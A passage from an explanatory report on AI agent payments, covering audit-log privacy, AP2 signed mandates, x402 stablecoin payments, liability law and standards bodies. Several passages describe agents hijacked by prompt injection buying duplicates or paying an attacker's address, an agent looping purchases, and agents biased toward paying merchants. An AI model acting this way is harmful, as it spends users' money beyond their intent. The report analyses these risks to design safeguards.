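The seven records reveal much more about the user than the two transactions do. If they were public, the data provider would learn that the user's limit was 100 USDC and could raise its price from 90. Other instructions might contain medical or business information. *ERC-8301*, another Ethereum proposal, would put the chain of an agent's tasks and replies on the ledger so that anyone could follow each step. This would make outside checks easier, but users could not later withdraw what they had published.

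Shared identifiers also weaken privacy. If both transactions contained `task-7`, anyone could see that the same user controlled the Ethereum and Arbitrum accounts. Even off the ledger, companies that receive the same trace identifier can combine what they know about the user. *Agent Identity Architecture*, an Internet-Draft from April 2026, avoids global identifiers for this reason.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a hash of a conversation and keeping its content elsewhere. A plain hash may not hide much, though. If someone knows everything in a payment record except an amount between 0.01 and 1,000.00 USDC, there are only 100,000 possibilities, and an ordinary computer can try them all in under a second. A commitment avoids this by adding a long random number *r*:

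*C* = *H*(*r* ‖ *e*)

The user publishes *C* and keeps *r* and the record *e* private. An auditor who later receives both can check that they match *C*. If the user chooses a different *r* on each chain, both transactions can contain a commitment to `task-7` without being visibly connected. But if the user loses *r* or the record, nobody can check the commitment. Publishing *C* also still reveals that something happened at a certain time.

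Selective disclosure lets the user show an auditor one record without the others. The operator builds a Merkle tree by hashing each record, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. With 1,024 records, an auditor needs one record and ten other hashes (320 bytes) to confirm that the record belongs to the tree. However, the user can leave out unfavorable records. A user who shows only `pol-3` proves that the signer allowed 90 USDC but conceals the refused attempt. If the auditor asks for all decisions about a task, the log needs a count of them that the user cannot change, so that the auditor can tell whether any are missing.

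A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *ERC-8150* proposes using one to confirm, before any money moves, that an agent's payments match an intent the user has signed. Checking a proof would use about 200,000 to 500,000 gas, roughly 10 to 24 times as much as a simple transfer on Ethereum. That fee might be reasonable for a large trade but not for a small data purchase. The proof also doesn't hide payments that the ledger shows.

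The operator can also restrict who can read the records. It can encrypt a trace identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or give each service a different identifier for the same task. The services then cannot track the user by comparing identifiers, but they also cannot investigate a fault together without the auditor. If the auditor loses its key or works too closely with the operator, the records may be useless to the user.

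The May version of the auditing draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, includes a similar measure for requests that leave a company. The company replaces the list of earlier participants with an opaque identifier and keeps the key to it in its own store. Other companies then learn less about the user, but the company that sent the request can delete the key and break the trail at the point where its own agent was involved. An independent auditor should therefore receive a copy of the key when the company creates the identifier, before anyone has a reason to delete it.

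## Signed payment mandates, and who answers for a loss

Even if an auditor can prove exactly what a user asked for, that doesn't settle who pays for a bad purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to supply evidence for such disputes. It uses mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, and released version 0.2, which lets an agent buy while the user is away.

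### One purchase under AP2

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of a pair of gold sneakers for $199. The user lets an agent buy one pair from one merchant, for at most $200, within an hour. With the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts two *open mandates*. The Checkout Mandate names the model, the quantity and the merchant. The Payment Mandate names the payee and the $200 limit. Both contain the agent's public key.
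2. A trusted screen, for instance in a wallet app, shows the drafts to the user, who approves and signs them. No AI model may control this screen.
3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout, which lists the sneakers and the price.
4. The agent writes two *closed mandates* for this particular checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. A credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandates and issues a payment token.
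6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandates. Its payment processor checks the Payment Mandates and takes the payment.
7. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Let *O* be an open mandate, *C* the closed mandate that goes with it, and *H* again the fingerprint function. Whoever checks *C* should accept it only if:

- the signature on *O* is valid;
- the signature on *C* matches the agent's key in *O*;
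- *C* contains *H*(*O*);
- *C* satisfies every constraint in *O*.

Both closed mandates also contain *H*(*J*), where *J* is the checkout the merchant signed. A thief can't use the Payment Mandate for the sneakers to pay for a television, because the television's checkout has a different fingerprint. If the merchant raises the price to $249, the payment exceeds the $200 limit and fails.

A party that doesn't recognise a constraint has to treat it as failed. It can then ask for the user to come back and approve the final purchase. Wallets need this safe default when a blockchain cannot enforce part of a policy.

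Splitting the mandates also protects the user's bargaining position. The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate but not the Payment Mandate, so it doesn't learn that the user would have paid $200. The user loses this advantage if the merchant is its own payment processor, which AP2 allows.

### Weak points in the chain

In one of AP2's two models, the company that provides the agent shows the user an open mandate and then signs it with the company's own key, so the signature isn't the user's. If the user later disputes the purchase, the company's main evidence is a signature it made itself. AP2 requires the company to keep this key away from the agent, but the signature alone doesn't show that the user saw the mandate.

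AP2 also does too little to prevent duplicate purchases. It assumes that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. But its main defence against buying the sneakers twice is a rule that the agent must not sign another closed mandate until a receipt shows that the first was rejected. The security section assigns this duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the AI model. The implementation advice more sensibly suggests that ordinary code check each mandate before it is signed. Credential providers and card networks may reject duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If they don't, a hijacked agent with access to its signing key could buy two pairs for $398, because the $200 limit applies to each payment separately.

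A separate budget constraint limits the total of repeated payments. As with a budget shared across several blockchains, somebody has to keep a single total. If a mandate with a budget of $1,000 allows two cards and each provider counts only its own payments, the agent can spend $2,000.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so the sneaker mandate correctly gives $200 as 20000. But its short example of the same constraint has a maximum of 100.50, and the budget example gives 1000.00 without a unit. A program that reads 20000 as dollars would allow a hundred times what the user intended.

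### Stablecoin payments through x402

Under x402, a server that requires payment responds to a web request with status code 402 ("Payment Required"), a price and an address. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached.

x402 settles one payment for one request. Whoever controls the wallet decides how much to spend each day, which sellers to use and whether the data is worth its price. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and buys a $1 report 1,000 times, the user has spent $1,000, even though every payment is correct under x402.

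A mandate could supply the missing limits, but the integration of AP2 with x402 is unfinished. AP2 includes a sample purchase through x402, and a separate project combines x402 with Google's protocol for communication between agents. That project's developers plan to align it with AP2 over time. AP2's documentation says crypto is supported "from day one", but its list of goals puts cards in the initial version and digital currencies on the roadmap.

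In a stablecoin purchase, the user's wallet could act as the credential provider and check the Payment Mandate before it signs the transfer. The USDC contract doesn't check mandates, so the wallet's check limits the agent only if the agent cannot sign transfers without the wallet.

The wallet would also have to translate the mandate into blockchain terms. AP2 identifies the currency by a three-letter code such as USD, and the merchant by an identifier, a name and an optional website, with no standard field for the merchant's blockchain address. A limit of 200 USD doesn't specify whether USDC on Arbitrum counts, and a hijacked agent could give the wallet an attacker's address along with a mandate that names the right merchant. Developers could prevent that substitution by putting a CAIP-10 address, which includes the chain, in the merchant's identifier, but only if wallets and merchants agreed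 to read the identifier as an address.

### The same evidence with different remedies

Suppose the merchant takes the money and never sends the sneakers. The user has the mandates, the signed checkout and both receipts. If the user paid by card, the card network can compare this evidence with the complaint and reverse the charge. If the agent paid in USDC on Ethereum, the evidence is just as good, but nobody there hears disputes or returns payments. The user has to persuade the merchant to refund the money or sue it.

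| What went wrong | Paid by card | Paid in USDC from the user's own account |
|---|---|---|
| The payment broke the mandate | The card issuer can return the money, and the mandate supports the claim | Nobody can reverse the payment; the user may have a claim against whoever should have checked the mandate |
| The payment fitted the mandate, but the goods never arrived | The user can dispute the charge | The merchant has to agree to a refund, or a court has to order one |
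| The goods arrived as ordered, but the agent chose badly | No clear rule | No clear rule, and no reversal |

Holding the payment in a smart contract, as a contributor proposed for ERC-8004, would help when goods never arrive, but someone has to confirm whether they were delivered. For a data purchase of a few cents, a card dispute or such a contract is too much trouble, and a low spending limit protects the user better.

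AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves out of scope how disputes are handled and how long anyone must keep the mandates. It lists the agent and the merchant as the parties who may be able to supply the Checkout Mandate. If the agent's operator has deleted its copy, the user has to ask the merchant, their opponent in the dispute. Users should therefore keep copies where the agent cannot delete them.

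### Authority to spend and authority to judge

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, discusses the last row of the table. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday for $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The user authorized the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. She concludes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and that current payment systems can verify only that the spending was authorized.

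Better mandates would prevent part of this loss. AP2 lets developers define new constraints, so a mandate could include the dates, a requirement for checked bags, and a rule that the agent must ask before buying anything nonrefundable. Wagman wants mandates to have this kind of detail. But each constraint works only if merchants can interpret it, and every extra condition gives the agent another reason to interrupt the user. Some wishes, such as a hotel with a pleasant atmosphere, are too vague to check.

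More detailed mandates could also shift the blame to the user. Suppose the user asks for "the long weekend", the agent writes the wrong dates into the mandate, and the user signs it without noticing. The agent's provider can then argue that the user approved those dates by signing. That seems unfair if the dates are on the last of three screens, but more reasonable if they appear on a single screen with little else.

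Wagman proposes settling such cases in advance, for instance by placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. In the holiday example, that party would probably be the agent's provider if the model misread a clear instruction, and the airline if it ignored a constraint it had agreed to check. She cites the introduction of chip cards as a precedent, when the card industry made the party that had not adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Card networks can impose such a rule through their contracts, but nobody has comparable contracts with all the users and merchants of a public blockchain.

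She also wants agents to have a duty of loyalty to their users. If an agent's provider earns fees from merchants or sells them placement, the agent may favour those merchants, and a signed mandate would not reveal it.

### What the law settles

In law, an AI agent acts for a principal, who Gong says is still a person or an institution. It is harder to determine when the agent's actions bind that principal.

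US law partly settles this. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted by nearly every state, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A user therefore can't cancel the hotel booking just because no human read it. Neither act specifies whether a purchase is attributable to the user when the agent ignored its instructions or followed an attacker's.

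Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. The payer's provider must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the business day after learning of it. A record that somebody used the payer's card or login does not necessarily prove consent. A signed mandate would be stronger evidence, which could help the provider as much as the payer. If a hijacked agent buys something within the mandate's limits, the provider can argue that the payer agreed to it.

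In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorized electronic transfers from their bank accounts. This protection does not cover transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An AI agent is not a person, so a court might have to decide whether giving an agent access counts as giving access to the company behind it.

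The European and American refund rules both make a financial institution responsible for the refund. A user who pays USDC from their own smart account has no such institution to claim against, and neither set of rules has a provision on AI agents that pay from blockchain accounts.

Newer measures do not fill this gap. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that Singapore's financial regulator issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October, to take effect a year later. Banks would have to list their payment agents in an inventory, assess the risks and show that their boards oversee them. The guidelines cover how a bank manages its agents, but not who bears a customer's loss. In the US, two senators introduced a bill on 1 October that would extend liability for computer crime to the developers and operators of agents that cause hacking damage. The bill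 is not law, and it would not cover a customer whose agent booked a bad holiday, because no hacking is involved.

Cross also cites a 2024 ruling against Air Canada by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which the article misdates to 2022. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling supports holding a company to what its agent tells customers, but it doesn't decide what users can recover from the maker of their own agent.

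### How companies allocate the risk

According to The Paypers, Coinbase leaves the risk of agents' transactions with its customers on the grounds that they direct all of their agents' activity. Customers also bear the risk of any use of their data by outside AI providers. Leaving the transaction risk with customers is hard to defend when Coinbase's own check fails, for instance by letting through an order above the customer's limit.

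OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet keeps more of the existing protection. Wagman reports that the wallet, launched in November 2026, leaves delivery and returns to merchants and preserves the usual rights to dispute a card payment. The user also has to approve every purchase, which avoids most questions about whether the agent had authority to buy. Wagman expects this requirement to disappear, because it makes the agent little more than a faster way to check out.

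Merchants and banks are adding their own controls. Cross's article is a secondary account, but it describes several from October 2026:

- Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which would let customers set spending limits or require their approval before an agent completes a purchase.
- JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab were blocking outside agents from moving customers' money, though agents could still read account data.
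- FIS, a payments processor, argued for separate virtual cards for agents, with a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an automatic expiry date.

The virtual card resembles TON's separate agent wallet but adds a recipient list. The banks' block is the strictest of these measures, and it also stops agents that customers chose deliberately. It may make customers less safe if they respond by moving money to accounts with fewer checks.

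Cross adds that under current card network rules, merchants are liable by default for disputed purchases made by agents. That is probably too broad, because the outcome depends on the type of dispute, but such a default would explain why merchants want proof of an agent's authority.

### Who can make the rules stick

In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced two lines of work on agents. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a group on how users delegate actions to agents. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, which is developing specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework by Mastercard and Google for recording what a user authorized. According to the Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the first group's work includes revocation, which AP2 mostly handles by recommending short expiry times.

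Certification may matter more than the specifications. In Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, FIDO's chief executive calls a certification programme the core deliverable of its related work on digital credentials. FIDO can refuse to certify a product, but it can't make a merchant use a certified one. Mastercard and Visa could write FIDO's rules into their contracts with banks and merchants.

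Other bodies have different powers:

- EMVCo, the technical body for card payments, published a draft framework for agents and took comments until 30 September 2026. The card networks that own EMVCo can require companies to follow its specifications.
- The Internet Engineering Task Force cannot make developers adopt its standards. AP2 uses one of its finished formats for signed records, but the extension that chains an open mandate to a closed one is still an individual's draft.
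- NIST, the US government's standards agency, is not a regulator. Its guidance binds private companies only if a law, a regulator or a contract adopts it.
- Ethereum's ERC process cannot make any wallet adopt a proposal. Once a smart account runs the code, however, the chain applies its rules to every agent that uses the account, without anyone going to court.

None of these bodies can assign a loss to someone who has not agreed to its rules; only a legislature, a regulator or a court can do that. Wagman also doubts that the companies writing the standards would agree on liability among themselves, because each would prefer someone else to pay.

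The card proposals differ on where to find the user's current instructions. Under AP2, the agent presents a signed mandate that it carries. EMVCo's draft adds *Intent Services*, shared registers in which payment companies could record and look up what a consumer has authorized. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today. A register could keep one total for a budget that covers several cards, and could gather a customer's instructions in one place, whereas AP2 divides them between the merchant and the payment companies.

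EMVCo presents its work as a complement to Verifiable Intent, but the two can differ on whether a purchase is still authorized. Suppose a user cancels the sneaker purchase in the register at 14:00, but the signed mandate doesn't expire until 14:30. A merchant that checks only the signatures will still accept the mandate at 14:15. The standards would have to require merchants to check the register before each payment and specify what to do when it is offline.

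A similar conflict arises between AP2 and Ethereum's drafts. A user might sign a mandate for a $200 purchase while an ERC-7715 permission limits the same agent to 100 USDC a day. The merchant would accept the mandate, and the smart account would then reject the payment. If the permission were broader than the mandate, the account could make a payment that the mandate forbids. A wallet could avoid both errors by creating the mandate and the permission from one instruction and requiring each payment to satisfy both.

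PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) expects no single protocol to win, so wallets will probably have to do this matching for some time. EMVCo names FIDO, the OpenID Foundation, the OpenWallet Foundation and the World Wide Web Consortium as partners, none of which runs Ethereum's ERC process. AP2's developers say they have worked with the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask and Coinbase, so a common translation between mandates and onchain permissions is more likely to come from AP2 than from EMVCo.
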